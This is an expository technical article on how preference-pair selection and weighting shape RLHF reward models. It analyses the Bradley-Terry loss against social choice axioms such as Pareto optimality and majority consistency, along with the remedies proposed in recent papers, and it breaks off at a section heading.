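# Curating and reweighting preference pairs to align reward models

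## Preference pairs, reward models and voting

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements about its outputs. Developers use it where no program can check whether an answer is right, such as when judging how clear an explanation is or how much caution a medical query deserves. People, or another model, compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer fits a reward model to these comparisons, which gives any response a numerical score, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. When people disagree about which response is better, fitting the reward model also determines whose judgement prevails. The outcome depends partly on which comparisons the dataset contains and how much each counts, and a developer can change both.

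### From a comparison to a score

A preference pair, or comparison, consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a typical way of making them. About 40 contractors received prompts with four to nine responses each and ranked each prompt's responses from best to worst. Each ranking yielded a pair for every two responses, so four responses gave six pairs and nine gave 36. Although OpenAI had screened and instructed the labellers, any two of them agreed on only about 73% of comparisons.

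Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, describes an eight-point scale that labellers used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude to mark how much better one response was than the other. Almost everyone reduces such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the strength of the preference. Some pairs don't need a labeller. A developer can sample one response with an instruction such as "use only lowercase" and one without it, then use a few lines of code to confirm which response complies.

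The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number. Developers use that number to pick the best of several candidate responses or as the reward in reinforcement learning. The standard way to fit it comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives in full. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the model sets the probability that a judge prefers A at

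σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Only the gap between the scores matters, since adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label gives the Bradley-Terry loss for one pair:

log(1 + exp(score of the rejected response − score of the preferred response)).

Suppose a reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, and the labeller preferred A. The gap is 0.8, the predicted probability of the label is 0.69, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.37. If the labeller had preferred B, the loss would be log(1 + exp(0.8)) = 1.17. Equal scores give a loss of log 2, about 0.69, for either label. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss over all pairs. If ten people label this one pair and seven prefer A, the total is smallest when the predicted probability that A is preferred equals 0.7, which means a gap of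 log(7/3), or 0.85. If all ten prefer A, widening the gap always reduces the loss, so no finite gap minimizes it.

### Who the voters are

When a pair gets seven labels for one response and three for the other, the labels resemble votes, and much of the recent theory treats them as votes. A voter is anyone or anything that labels pairs consistently, such as a human annotator. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic showed in *Constitutional AI* that a written principle can also serve as a voter. They gave a language model a conversation, two candidate responses and one principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen, and asked which response was less harmful by that principle. They used the model's probabilities for the two options as the label, so a pair could count, for example, 0.7 for one response and 0.3 for the other. They then trained a single model on 182,831 harmlessness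 comparisons produced this way and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proposes treating each principle as a voter. One reason is that a handful of principles will often all agree on a pair, while a large crowd of raters seldom will, so unanimity becomes common enough to matter. However, this only loosely matches real constitutional training. In Bai and colleagues' procedure, each harmlessness pair is labelled under one sampled principle, and people judged helpfulness on different pairs, so nobody observes how all the voters would have judged any given pair.

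The reward model does not observe the voter's identity either. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for this and anything else that affects the label without being an input to the reward model. They trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which half the labels were based on helpfulness and honesty and half on harmlessness. They then tested how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer for 52.4% of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness labels for 3.7%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%. On ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model judged helpfulness no better than chance (49.5% accuracy), while the combined model reached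 68.2%. The combined model is therefore a fairly usable compromise between the two objectives, but no one decided how to balance them.

### Linear rewards and difference vectors

Exact results about such compromises require a model of what voters want. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) supply a simple one in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They fix an embedding, a map that turns each response into a list of d numbers, and consider only linear rewards, in which the score of a response x is the inner product ⟨θ, x⟩ of its embedding with a learned vector θ. Each voter i also has a vector v_i and prefers the response with the larger ⟨v_i, x⟩. The final layer of an ordinary reward model is linear in this sense, but ordinary training usually also changes the layers beneath it, while the theory treats those layers as fixed. Hollender and Kraiczy defend linear voters by citing the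 Linear Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that some high-level concepts correspond roughly to directions in a model's internal representations. This conjecture is a reason to study the linear case, but it falls well short of showing that real principles are linear.

In a hypothetical example, three responses to a question about the dose of a medicine have embeddings with two coordinates, helpfulness and harmlessness. Response A gives an exact dose with no warnings and has embedding (2, 0). Response B gives the usual range with sensible warnings and has embedding (1, 2). Response C is a vague remark and has embedding (0, 1). Three voters judge by helpfulness alone, with vector (1, 0), and two judge by harmlessness alone, with vector (0, 1). For each pair of responses, the difference vector is the embedding of one minus the embedding of the other.

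| Pair | Difference vector | Three helpfulness voters | Two harmlessness voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A − B = (1, −2) | prefer A | prefer B |
| A against C | A − C = (2, −1) | prefer A | prefer C |
| B against C | B − C = (1, 1) | prefer B | prefer B |

B against C is a unanimous pair, and the pairs that involve A are disputed.

A linear voter prefers B to C exactly when ⟨v, B − C⟩ is positive. Multiplying B − C by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so the vote depends only on the direction of B − C. If the embedding placed B and C ten times closer together, with a difference of (0.1, 0.1), all five voters would vote the same way as before.

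The loss would change, however. The score gap that enters it is ⟨θ, B − C⟩, which shrinks tenfold along with the difference vector. How much that matters follows from an identity:

log(1 + exp(m)) − log(1 + exp(−m)) = m.

Scoring a pair the wrong way round by a gap m gives a loss exactly m higher than scoring it the right way round by the same gap. With θ = (1, 1), reversing the long version of the pair raises the loss by 2, and reversing the short version raises it by 0.2. A long difference vector therefore has more influence on θ than a short one in the same direction, although both record the same votes and nobody asked the labellers how far apart the embedding should place the responses. A full description of the training data in this setting has to include the comparison distribution, meaning how the pairs are spread over directions and lengths, and with what weights.

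### Two requirements on the outcome

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, researchers judge a voting rule by axioms, which are conditions its outcome should always meet. Two of these axioms recur throughout the work on reward models.

Pareto optimality (PO) requires that when every voter prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. In the example, all five voters prefer B to C, so PO requires r(B) > r(C) but does not constrain r(A).

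Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) also covers disputed pairs. If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, PMC requires the reward to reproduce it. Here A beats B by three votes to two, A beats C by three to two and B beats C by five to zero, so PMC requires the order A, B, C. Such a ranking does not always exist. With one voter each for the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so PMC imposes no requirement. Ge and colleagues add the condition that some linear reward must be able to produce the ranking, and θ = (1, 0) does so in the five-voter example.

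PMC is easier to doubt than PO. Every standard voting rule satisfies PO when the candidates are simply a list, and it is hard to think of a reason for scoring C above B, though loss-based training of a linear reward can still score them that way. In the example, PMC reproduces the ranking of the three helpfulness voters and gives the other two no influence. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that when two camps have different directions, the outcome PMC requires can flip entirely as one camp's share passes one half, and that a designer may well prefer something in between.

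Both axioms also need some translation, because training a reward model is not quite an election. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists how the two differ. An election picks a winner from a short, fixed list of candidates, and every voter can rank all of them. A reward model has to score any response to any prompt, including those no evaluator saw. Each evaluator judges only a small sample, and the evaluators may not represent the population whose preferences matter. Dai and Fleisig therefore restate unanimity to cover unseen responses and a population of voters. Under their version, if everyone in the population prefers one response to another by more than some margin, its reward must exceed the other's by more than that margin.

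Dai and Fleisig's version of the majority condition departs further from the original because it averages the voters' margins, while PMC counts the voters on each side. In the example, the average voter vector is (0.6, 0.4), and its inner product with A − B is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Their condition therefore requires B to outscore A, the reverse of what PMC requires, because the two harmlessness voters prefer B by a wider margin than the three helpfulness voters prefer A. Below, PMC always refers to the version that counts voters.

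### What the Bradley-Terry loss computes

Hollender and Kraiczy call a way of aggregating preferences a loss-based rule if it outputs the reward with the smallest total loss over pairs. Fitting a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss is one such rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in a favourable case, it ranks responses by their Borda count, a familiar voting method.

In a Borda election, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. The three helpfulness voters rank A, B, C and the two harmlessness voters rank B, C, A, so A gets six points, B seven and C two. Siththaranjan and colleagues use an equivalent definition, in which the Borda count of a response is the share of voters who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over all alternatives.

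At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero, so the sum of the response's vote shares against all its rivals equals the sum of the win probabilities that the fitted model predicts for it. The predicted sum rises with the response's own score, so a response with a larger vote total must have a higher score. The theorem also includes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a minimum exists and does not change the ordering. In the example, the vote totals are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. Solving the equations without the penalty, with C's score fixed at zero, gives A a score of about 1.24 and B about 1.55.

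So the fit puts B first. Like the Borda count in general, it satisfies PO and violates PMC. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the known defects that RLHF inherits that the Borda count can fail to rank first a candidate that beats every other head to head, as A does here. One could equally argue that B is the sensible winner, because no voter ranks it last, while two of the five rank A last.

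The theorem's conditions matter more than that disagreement. The theorem assumes unlimited data, with every pair of responses equally likely to come up, and lets each response's score vary freely. Real datasets cover a tiny and uneven fraction of the possible pairs, and real reward models compute scores from shared parameters. In the example, a linear reward with θ = (0.93, 0.62) reproduces the fitted scores, but three responses in two dimensions are an easy case. Ge and colleagues note that no linear rule can implement the Borda count in general.

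### Pairs and weights as a lever

Training minimises a weighted sum of the Bradley-Terry losses for each pair in the dataset. If nobody sets the weights, each pair's weight is the number of times it appears. Reweighting multiplies a pair's term by a chosen positive number, which can change the outcome without changing any labels. Suppose the developer in the example triples the weight of the comparison between A and B and leaves the other weights unchanged. The fitted scores become about 1.45 for A and 1.33 for B, with C still at zero, and the ranking now satisfies PMC. The ranking changes once the multiplier exceeds two. Collecting three times as many labels on that pair, with the same three-to-two split, would have had the same effect, and the developer might not have noticed.

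Developers already make such choices, usually for other reasons. In InstructGPT, a prompt with nine responses produced six times as many pairs as a prompt with four. The team found that shuffling the pairs together made the reward model overfit, so they processed each prompt's pairs as one group and divided the loss by the number of pairs. This also stopped prompts with many responses from counting more than others. In the *Constitutional AI* mixture, harmlessness comparisons made up 57% of the pairs. Bai and colleagues had generated one such comparison for each prompt from an earlier training stage, so the number of those prompts partly determined the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness.

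## How training can overrule a unanimous preference

When helpfulness and harmlessness voters disagree about a pair, the mixture of pairs in the training data affects whose preference the reward model follows. More surprisingly, the mixture can also determine how the model ranks pairs on which every voter agrees. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward can violate PO even when every voter has labelled every pair without error and training has found the exact minimum of the loss, so more labels of the same kind or a better optimiser would not help. This can happen even though widening the reward gap on a unanimous pair in the right direction always lowers that pair's loss.

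### One voter and a reward vector of fixed length

Hollender and Kraiczy isolate the cause in an example with a single voter. The voter's vector is (ε, 1), with 0 < ε < 1, and there are three responses, X at (1, 0), Y at (0, 0) and Z at (−δ, δ), where δ is small. The reward vector θ can be any vector of length one. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the voter's scores are 0.5 for X, 0.05 for Z and 0 for Y, so the voter prefers X to Z and Z to Y.

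The loss is lowest when θ is about (0.998, 0.055), which scores Z below Y. The voter's vector, rescaled to length one, is (0.45, 0.89). Using it as θ would rank all three pairs correctly but give a higher loss.

| Pair, preferred response first | Difference vector | Gap with θ = (0.45, 0.89) | Loss | Gap with θ = (0.998, 0.055) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.494 | 1.00 | 0.314 |
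| X over Z | (1.1, −0.1) | 0.40 | 0.512 | 1.09 | 0.289 |
| Z over Y | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.04 | 0.671 | −0.09 | 0.741 |
| Total | | | 1.677 | | 1.344 |

Turning θ towards the first axis more than doubles the gaps on the two pairs that involve X, which lowers the loss by about 0.40. It also wrongly scores Z below Y, but this raises the loss by only 0.07 because their difference vector is short. Among the unit vectors that do not score Z below Y, (0.71, 0.71) has the lowest loss, 1.495, and it scores the two equally.

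The limit on θ's length causes the reversal. Without it, θ = (50, 100) would rank all three pairs correctly with a total loss of about 0.007, and longer vectors in the same direction would lower the loss further. When θ is limited to one unit of length, changing its direction to reduce the loss on some pairs increases the loss on others. This can happen even when Z and Y are not close together. With ε = 0.5, the reversal persists for every δ below 1, because increasing the first coordinate lowers the loss on two of the three pairs and raises it on only one. At δ = 1, the voter becomes indifferent between X and Z.

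### Two camps and six responses

Like ordinary training, the counterexample of Ge and colleagues does not fix the length of θ. It has three responses: a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). A majority of the voters, with share p, have the vector (1, 1) and rank them a, b, c. The rest have the vector (−1, 0) and rank them c, b, a, so the two groups disagree on every pair. With p = 0.6, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest at about θ = (0.27, 0). The second coordinate is exactly zero because the scores that minimize the loss put b halfway between a and c.

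The next step duplicates each response, with the copies a′, b′ and c′ initially in the same positions as the originals. Each of the three old comparisons now occurs four times, once for each combination of originals and copies. Each comparison of a response with its own copy adds a constant log 2, because identical embeddings get identical scores. The new total is therefore four times the old loss plus 3 log 2, and the same θ minimises it. At this stage, the comparison between c and c′ does not affect θ.

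Ge and colleagues then move the copies slightly, to

a′ = (2 − ε, 1), b′ = (1 − ε, 1), c′ = (−ε, δε),

where ε is now a small shift and δ sets how far c′ moves up relative to how far it moves left. A small shift changes the loss only slightly, and a standard result on continuous optimisation, Berge's maximum theorem, guarantees that the minimising θ stays close to where it was. So θ still points almost along the first axis, and moving c′ to the left lowers its score. The minority likes any move to the left. For the majority, c′ gains (δ − 1)ε over c, so both camps prefer c′ if δ is greater than 1.

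The published proof sets δ between 0 and 1 and gives the majority's score for c′ the wrong sign. The majority would in fact prefer c, so the pair would not be unanimous. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, rebuilds the example as a simulation, notes that unanimity requires δ > 1 and uses δ = 2. The theorem still holds after this correction. With a strictly convex loss such as Bradley-Terry, the second coordinate of θ starts at zero, so the size of δ does not affect the argument. If the loss is convex but not strictly convex, giving the majority the vector (1, 2/δ) produces the intended ranking even with a small δ.

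With p = 0.6, ε = 0.01 and δ = 2, the fitted vector is about (0.26, 0.02):

| Response | Position | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| a′ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.54 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.28 |
| b′ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.28 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, but the fitted reward ranks c above c′. This also violates PMC, because the learned ranking differs from the majority's. The reversal requires the two responses to be similar, and in this instance it disappears once ε exceeds roughly 0.04.

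In Rawat's simulation, which adds some noise to the labels, the share of runs that violated the axioms rose with the number of labels per pair. With 2,000 labels per pair, Bradley-Terry training violated both PO and PMC in all thirty runs. Extra labels brought the fit closer to the minimum of the loss, which in this case violates the axioms.

Changing to another standard loss does not help either. The theorem covers any loss that can fall below its value at a tie and is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing as the rejected response's score rises relative to the preferred one's. This includes hinge loss and exponential loss. Ge and colleagues also note that earlier proofs of PMC violations relied on comparing some pairs more often than others, whereas here every pair gets the same number of labels.

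### Disagreement as a limit on the reward vector

The two examples share a mechanism, although only the first fixes the length of θ. The loss on a disputed pair, such as the seven-to-three split described earlier, is lowest at a finite gap and rises beyond it. If the difference vectors of the disputed pairs span the embedding space, lengthening θ in any direction eventually widens the gap on some disputed pair past its best value. The minimising θ therefore has a finite length even without an imposed limit.

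Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limit as a budget. How training allocates it depends on how often each direction occurs in the comparison distribution and on the length of the difference vectors. A pair's pull on θ equals its difference vector multiplied by the probability the model gives to the wrong answer, so a pair with a short vector can exert only a weak pull. In the six-response example, the difference between c′ and c has length 0.022. The difference between a and c is a hundred times longer, and the data contain four near-identical versions of that comparison. A disputed pair at its best gap exerts no pull, but it resists any change in θ along its direction, and this resistance grows with the square of the vector's length.

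The loss is a sum of penalties that depend on gaps, with no term for whether all voters agree. A unanimous pair still pulls in the right direction, but many long, disputed pairs can outweigh it.

Explicit limits, such as a penalty on large weights, have the same effect. The penalty restrains θ directly, so it can produce a reversal even with only one voter and no disagreement, as in the first example.

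### Would a more flexible model cure it?

There is some truth to the objection that a linear reward is too crude, since the Borda result above guarantees PO when each response's score can vary freely. Hollender and Kraiczy observe that three responses in a plane already have this freedom if they do not lie on one line, because a linear reward can then produce any gaps between their scores. With complete comparison data and no limit on θ, any finite minimum for three such responses satisfies PO. This is why the medicine example above, with three responses and two coordinates, showed no violation. A violation needs at least one more response, and four are enough, since the argument doesn't require duplicating all three points.

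Hollender and Kraiczy show that, in two important cases, no fixed number of parameters is enough to prevent training from overruling a unanimous preference, even though a model with more parameters can fit more responses exactly.

Their first theorem concerns rewards that are polynomials of the embedding coordinates. For any maximum degree k, there is a dataset on which the loss-minimising polynomial violates both PO and PMC. The loss must be strictly convex, differentiable, bounded below and increasing at zero, as the Bradley-Terry loss is. The dataset needs only two embedding dimensions, three voters and k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 responses for quadratic rewards and 112 for degree ten.

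The case k = 1, an ordinary linear reward, shows how the construction works. Let the coordinates be helpfulness and harmlessness, with two voters who care only about the first and one who cares only about the second. The construction gives these four responses:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| R | 1.52 | −2.04 |
| S | 1.88 | −2.75 |

All voters prefer Q to P because Q is slightly more helpful and slightly more harmless, but they disagree about every other pair. If P and Q were identical and every other response could get any score, the loss would be smallest with P and Q at 0, R at 0.52 and S at 0.88. The only linear reward that produces these scores has a weight of −1 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Moving Q to its actual position changes both weights to roughly −0.9. The reward still ranks S above R and R above P, as the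 majority prefers, but it scores Q below P because both weights are negative.

The vector (0.42, 0), which rewards only helpfulness, would rank all four responses as the majority does and also respect the unanimous preference. Its average loss per voter, summed over the five disputed pairs, is 3.22, compared with a minimum of 3.21. Training still selects the other vector, which matches the ideal gaps slightly more closely and so lowers the loss by about 0.01, even though (0.42, 0) satisfies both axioms.

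For a higher degree k, the proof uses more disputed responses to rule out other polynomials. It places k + 1 of them on each of k parallel lines, at points where minus the sum of the coordinates equals the ideal score. If another polynomial of degree at most k also fitted all the ideal scores, the difference between the two would be zero at every one of these points. A polynomial of degree at most k with k + 1 zeros on a line is zero along the whole line, so the difference would be zero on all k lines and must be a constant multiple of one fixed polynomial. It must also be zero at P, which lies on none of the lines, so it is zero everywhere. The downward-sloping reward, minus the sum of the coordinates, is therefore the unique best fit when P and Q coincide, and the best fit remains nearly the same when P and Q are separate but close enough together.

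The second theorem covers small neural networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of width w adds up w such units, each applied to a linear function of the embedding. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for every width of at least two, there is a finite bound on the parameters under which training can violate PO. They make the same assumptions about the loss and again need only two dimensions and three voters. The number of responses grows with the cube of the width, from 27 for width two to 1,683 for width ten. The theorem does not cover PMC.

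Here the proof uses up all the hidden units. Each unit can bend the reward surface along one line, and w lines divide the plane into at most 1 + w + w(w − 1)/2 regions. The network is linear within each region. The construction has w blocks of disputed responses, each with three times as many members as this maximum, so at least three members of every block fall in the same region. Three points that are not on one line determine a linear function, so the network has to reproduce a prescribed slope in each block. These slopes all differ, and producing them takes every unit, leaving none to bend the surface between the two responses of the unanimous pair, where it slopes the wrong way. The bound on the parameters makes the continuity argument work. It can be arbitrarily large but must be fixed before the two responses are separated.

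In both theorems, the dataset is chosen after the model is fixed. For a given dataset, a sufficiently large model can usually give the listed responses whatever scores minimise the loss, and then PO holds on those responses. This weakens the result as a criticism of modern reward models, which have far more parameters than the networks in the theorem. However, fitting the training responses does not guarantee that PO holds on responses outside the dataset, and the purpose of a reward model is to score those. The datasets are also highly contrived, with responses placed to match the ideal scores of a particular loss. The theorems prove that such datasets exist but do not show how closely real ones resemble them.

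No one has proved a comparable result for the models that developers use. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the impossibility extends to networks of any fixed depth and width on top of a frozen embedding, and to transformers of fixed architecture, given suitable bounds on the parameters. The conjecture seems plausible because a fixed architecture has limited freedom, which disputed pairs can use up. But the ReLU proof depends on counting the bends of a single layer, and deeper networks can combine bends in far more complicated ways.

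### What richer representations expose

Flexibility can also enter earlier, in the features that a network computes before its final score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that better features bring a cost of their own when voters disagree. If two responses have the same features, the model must give them the same score, so the representation determines which distinctions the reward can express. They compare a reward model's loss with that of an ideal predictor which knows the true vote share on every pair, and split the excess exactly into two parts:

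- The embedding loss measures the information about vote shares that disappears when the representation merges different responses.
- The agreement cost measures how far the vote shares that remain visible are from anything a single score per response could produce.

The example has three responses in a cycle, each of which beats the next with two-thirds of the votes. A coarse representation might merge the first and third, which forces a prediction of one half where the true share is one third. A finer one separates all three and has no embedding loss, but no set of scores can fit the votes. A two-thirds share requires a score gap of log 2, so the three gaps around the cycle should add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, but for any set of scores they add up to zero. Both representations do equally badly in this example, because the best reward under either one scores all three responses the same,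 with an excess loss of about 0.057 per pair. Refining the features only moves that loss from the first part, the embedding loss, to the second.

Dong and colleagues prove general lower bounds on the two parts, which move in opposite directions as the representation becomes finer. They measured both parts on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot dialogues, using features from pretrained sentence encoders for the real data. As they kept more dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often smallest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They also analyse repeated training in which the response distribution shifts towards high-scoring responses. Learning the representation and the reward together is not guaranteed to reach the best compromise, and the process can settle only where the reward no longer distinguishes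 between the responses in the data.

The claim that a representation can be too rich needs qualifying. If a finer representation keeps everything in the coarser one and the final layer can compute any function of it, the finer model can reproduce every reward available to the coarser one, so the best achievable total loss cannot rise. Any rise in the measured total must come from a restriction on the final layer or from the way the reward was fitted, not from the extra features themselves. The rise in agreement cost is a sounder finding, and it counts against the hope that better features will eliminate disagreement.

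This tradeoff also concerns a different failure from the reversal of a unanimous pair. Cycles raise the average loss, while a PO violation can occur even when the majority ranking is consistent, as the six responses show. Dong and colleagues cite the work on PO, but they say Hollender and Kraiczy showed that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can enforce both PO and PMC. That overstates the result, which covers only PO, for linear rewards and an idealised dataset with evenly spread directions and equal lengths.

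## Voting rules that keep the axioms, and what they need

Training on a sum of losses can overrule a unanimous preference because gains on some pairs can outweigh a mistake on another. A developer who does not want to change the data can replace the loss with a voting rule that treats unanimity as a constraint. The known rules of this type are combinatorial aggregation rules, which take a listed set of responses and search for an acceptable ranking by solving one or more optimisation problems.

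### Leximax Copeland subject to PO

The Copeland rule is a classical voting method that gives each candidate one point for every rival it beats by majority, then ranks the candidates by points. It satisfies both PO and PMC when any ranking of the candidates is allowed, but a linear reward cannot always reproduce its ranking. If three responses lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can rank them only in that order or the reverse, which rules out four of the six possible rankings.

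Ge and colleagues call a ranking feasible if some linear reward produces it without ties. Their rule, leximax Copeland subject to PO (LCPO), builds a feasible ranking from the top down:

1. Count each response's majority wins, and note every pair on which all voters agree.
2. For first place, take the response with the most wins and test whether some θ scores it above all the others while also ranking every unanimous pair correctly. If no θ does, test the response with the next most wins, and so on.
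3. Fix the response that passes, then fill the next place in the same way from the remaining responses, keeping the places already fixed.

Each test is a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints that standard software can solve efficiently. For every pair in which x must rank above y, the constraint is ⟨θ, x − y⟩ ≥ 1. The 1 is arbitrary, because any θ that ranks the pairs correctly can be scaled up until it meets the constraints.

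An example from Ge and colleagues shows a test failing. It has seven responses in three dimensions. E1, E2 and E3 lie one unit along each axis, F1, F2 and F3 lie at the opposite points, and M lies at (0.25, 0.25, 0.25). There are three voters:

| Voter's vector | Ranking |
|---|---|
| (1, 0.2, 0.1) | E1, M, E2, E3, F3, F2, F1 |
| (0.2, 1, 0.1) | E2, M, E1, E3, F3, F1, F2 |
| (0.2, 0.1, 1) | E3, M, E1, E2, F2, F1, F3 |

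Each voter has a different favourite and puts M second, so M beats every rival. The majorities form a consistent ranking: M, E1, E2, E3, F3, F2, F1. But no linear reward can put M first. M's score is a quarter of the sum of θ's coordinates, so it is at most three quarters of the largest absolute value among them. One of the other six responses always scores that largest value. LCPO therefore rejects M for first place and tries E1, which passes. M then passes for second place, and the rest follow in order of their wins, which gives the first voter's own ranking.

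In the worst case, m responses require m(m + 1)/2 programs, or about two million for 2,000 responses. If the first response tested for each place always passes, m programs are enough.

LCPO satisfies PO because every test includes the unanimous pairs. It satisfies PMC because, when the majority ranking is feasible, it is also the Copeland ranking, so every response passes the first time it is tested. In the six-response example above, where Bradley-Terry training failed, LCPO returns the majority's ranking, with c′ correctly above c. Ge and colleagues also prove that a response most voters rank first always comes first, and that a winner stays the winner if a voter moves it higher.

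The rule lacks separability, so two groups of voters can produce the same ranking separately but a different one when merged. This could affect a developer who collects votes in batches. The Kemeny rule, another classical method, picks the ranking with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with voters. When Ge and colleagues restricted it to feasible rankings, it remained separable but no longer satisfied PO. Adding unanimity as a constraint restored PO but made the rule no longer separable.

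### Why majority relations are not enough

The ordinary Copeland rule uses only majority relations, which show the winner of each pair but not the margin. LCPO also needs to know which pairs are unanimous. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only majority relations and outputs a linear reward must violate PO for some set of votes.

The proof uses nine responses in four dimensions. Eight lie one unit from the origin in either direction along the four axes, and the ninth, M, lies at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). M beats all the others by majority. As in the previous example, no linear reward can rank M first, so the rule must place at least one other response above it. For each of the eight, Ge and colleagues construct votes by five people that produce the same majorities but in which all five prefer M to that response. A rule that uses only majorities returns the same ranking for all these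 sets of votes, so in at least one set it ranks a response above M even though all five people prefer M.

The result also limits a simpler remedy, training a linear reward on each pair's majority label, which secures PMC but not PO.

### Testing whether a linear reward can satisfy the axioms

LCPO assumes that each voter's own ranking is feasible, which guarantees that the search can succeed because any voter's vector ranks all the unanimous pairs correctly. If the assumption fails, there may be no such vector, and without one LCPO cannot fill even the first place. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) objects that nobody can check the assumption without collecting complete rankings. The assumption is also restrictive, since in a fixed number of dimensions the number of feasible rankings grows only as a power of m, while the number of possible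 rankings is m!.

However, a developer can test directly whether the recorded preferences are compatible with a linear reward. A single linear program with a constraint for every unanimous pair shows whether a linear reward can satisfy PO. If the majority pairs contain no cycle, adding constraints for them tests both axioms together.

When the test fails, Nasipuri and colleagues use Gordan's theorem, a standard result on linear inequalities, to give a simple proof of the failure. Each required pair has a difference vector, which is the embedding of the response that should rank higher minus that of the other. Either some θ gives all these vectors positive scores, or some non-negative weights, not all zero, make them add up to zero. For example, if three responses with embeddings 0, 1 and 2 must rank in the order 1, 2, 0, the differences are 1 − 2 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. Twice the first plus the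 second is zero, so no θ can make both scores positive. If the embeddings are in general position, meaning they have no special alignments, a failure in d dimensions requires at least d + 2 responses.

This test is also useful to developers who don't plan to use LCPO. If no θ ranks all the unanimous pairs correctly with a given embedding, reweighting the pairs cannot produce one without changing the embedding.

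### Adding a correction to each response

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption about voters and let the reward depart from linearity where necessary. Each listed response gets its own additive correction, which they call slack:

score of x = ⟨θ, x⟩ + s(x).

A single linear program finds the θ and the corrections s(x) that minimise the sum of |s(x)|, subject to a score gap of at least η, a small positive number, on every required pair. Each coordinate of θ must lie between −1 and 1, since otherwise scaling up θ could make the corrections arbitrarily small in comparison. A solution always exists, because the corrections alone could produce any ranking.

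If the total correction is zero, a linear reward is sufficient. It may still be sufficient when the total is positive, because η may exceed the widest gap that θ can achieve within its limits.

No scores can satisfy every comparison in a majority cycle, so Nasipuri and colleagues remove a feedback arc set, a set of comparisons whose removal leaves no cycles. They order the responses by number of majority defeats, fewest first, and drop every majority comparison that contradicts this order. With an odd number of voters, this drops at most five times as many comparisons as necessary. Dropping all the majority comparisons whenever a cycle occurs could keep a response that beats every rival from ranking first, just because three other responses form a cycle.

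The procedure never drops a unanimous pair. If everyone prefers x to y, any response that beats x by majority also beats y. Since y also loses to x, it has more defeats than x and comes later in the order. A response that beats every other response has no defeats, so it comes first and keeps all its wins.

The corrected scores therefore satisfy PO on any data, and PMC whenever it applies. But a new response has no correction, so its score comes from θ alone, which can rank even the listed pairs badly. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with one voter and four responses at −3, −2, −1 and 60 on a line. The voter ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3. The smallest total correction, 3.03, comes with a negative θ, which by itself reverses four of the six pairs. A positive θ would reverse only two but needs larger corrections, totalling 4.95 in their solution.

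They therefore propose a penalised version, which adds a penalty for every required pair whose linear gap, ⟨θ, x − y⟩, is below η. The penalty is proportional to the shortfall, and a parameter λ sets its weight relative to the corrections. In the example, λ = 30 produces the positive θ.

This penalty is a hinge loss, one of the standard losses covered by the impossibility theorem for loss-based training, although here it applies to majority preferences instead of individual votes. The penalised program therefore partly returns to loss-based training. It also treats a pair decided five to zero the same as one decided three to two, because both enter the program only as majority preferences. Since the constraints contain only majority relations, the nine-response argument applies to θ, which can't guarantee PO without the corrections.

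### A test on deliberation data

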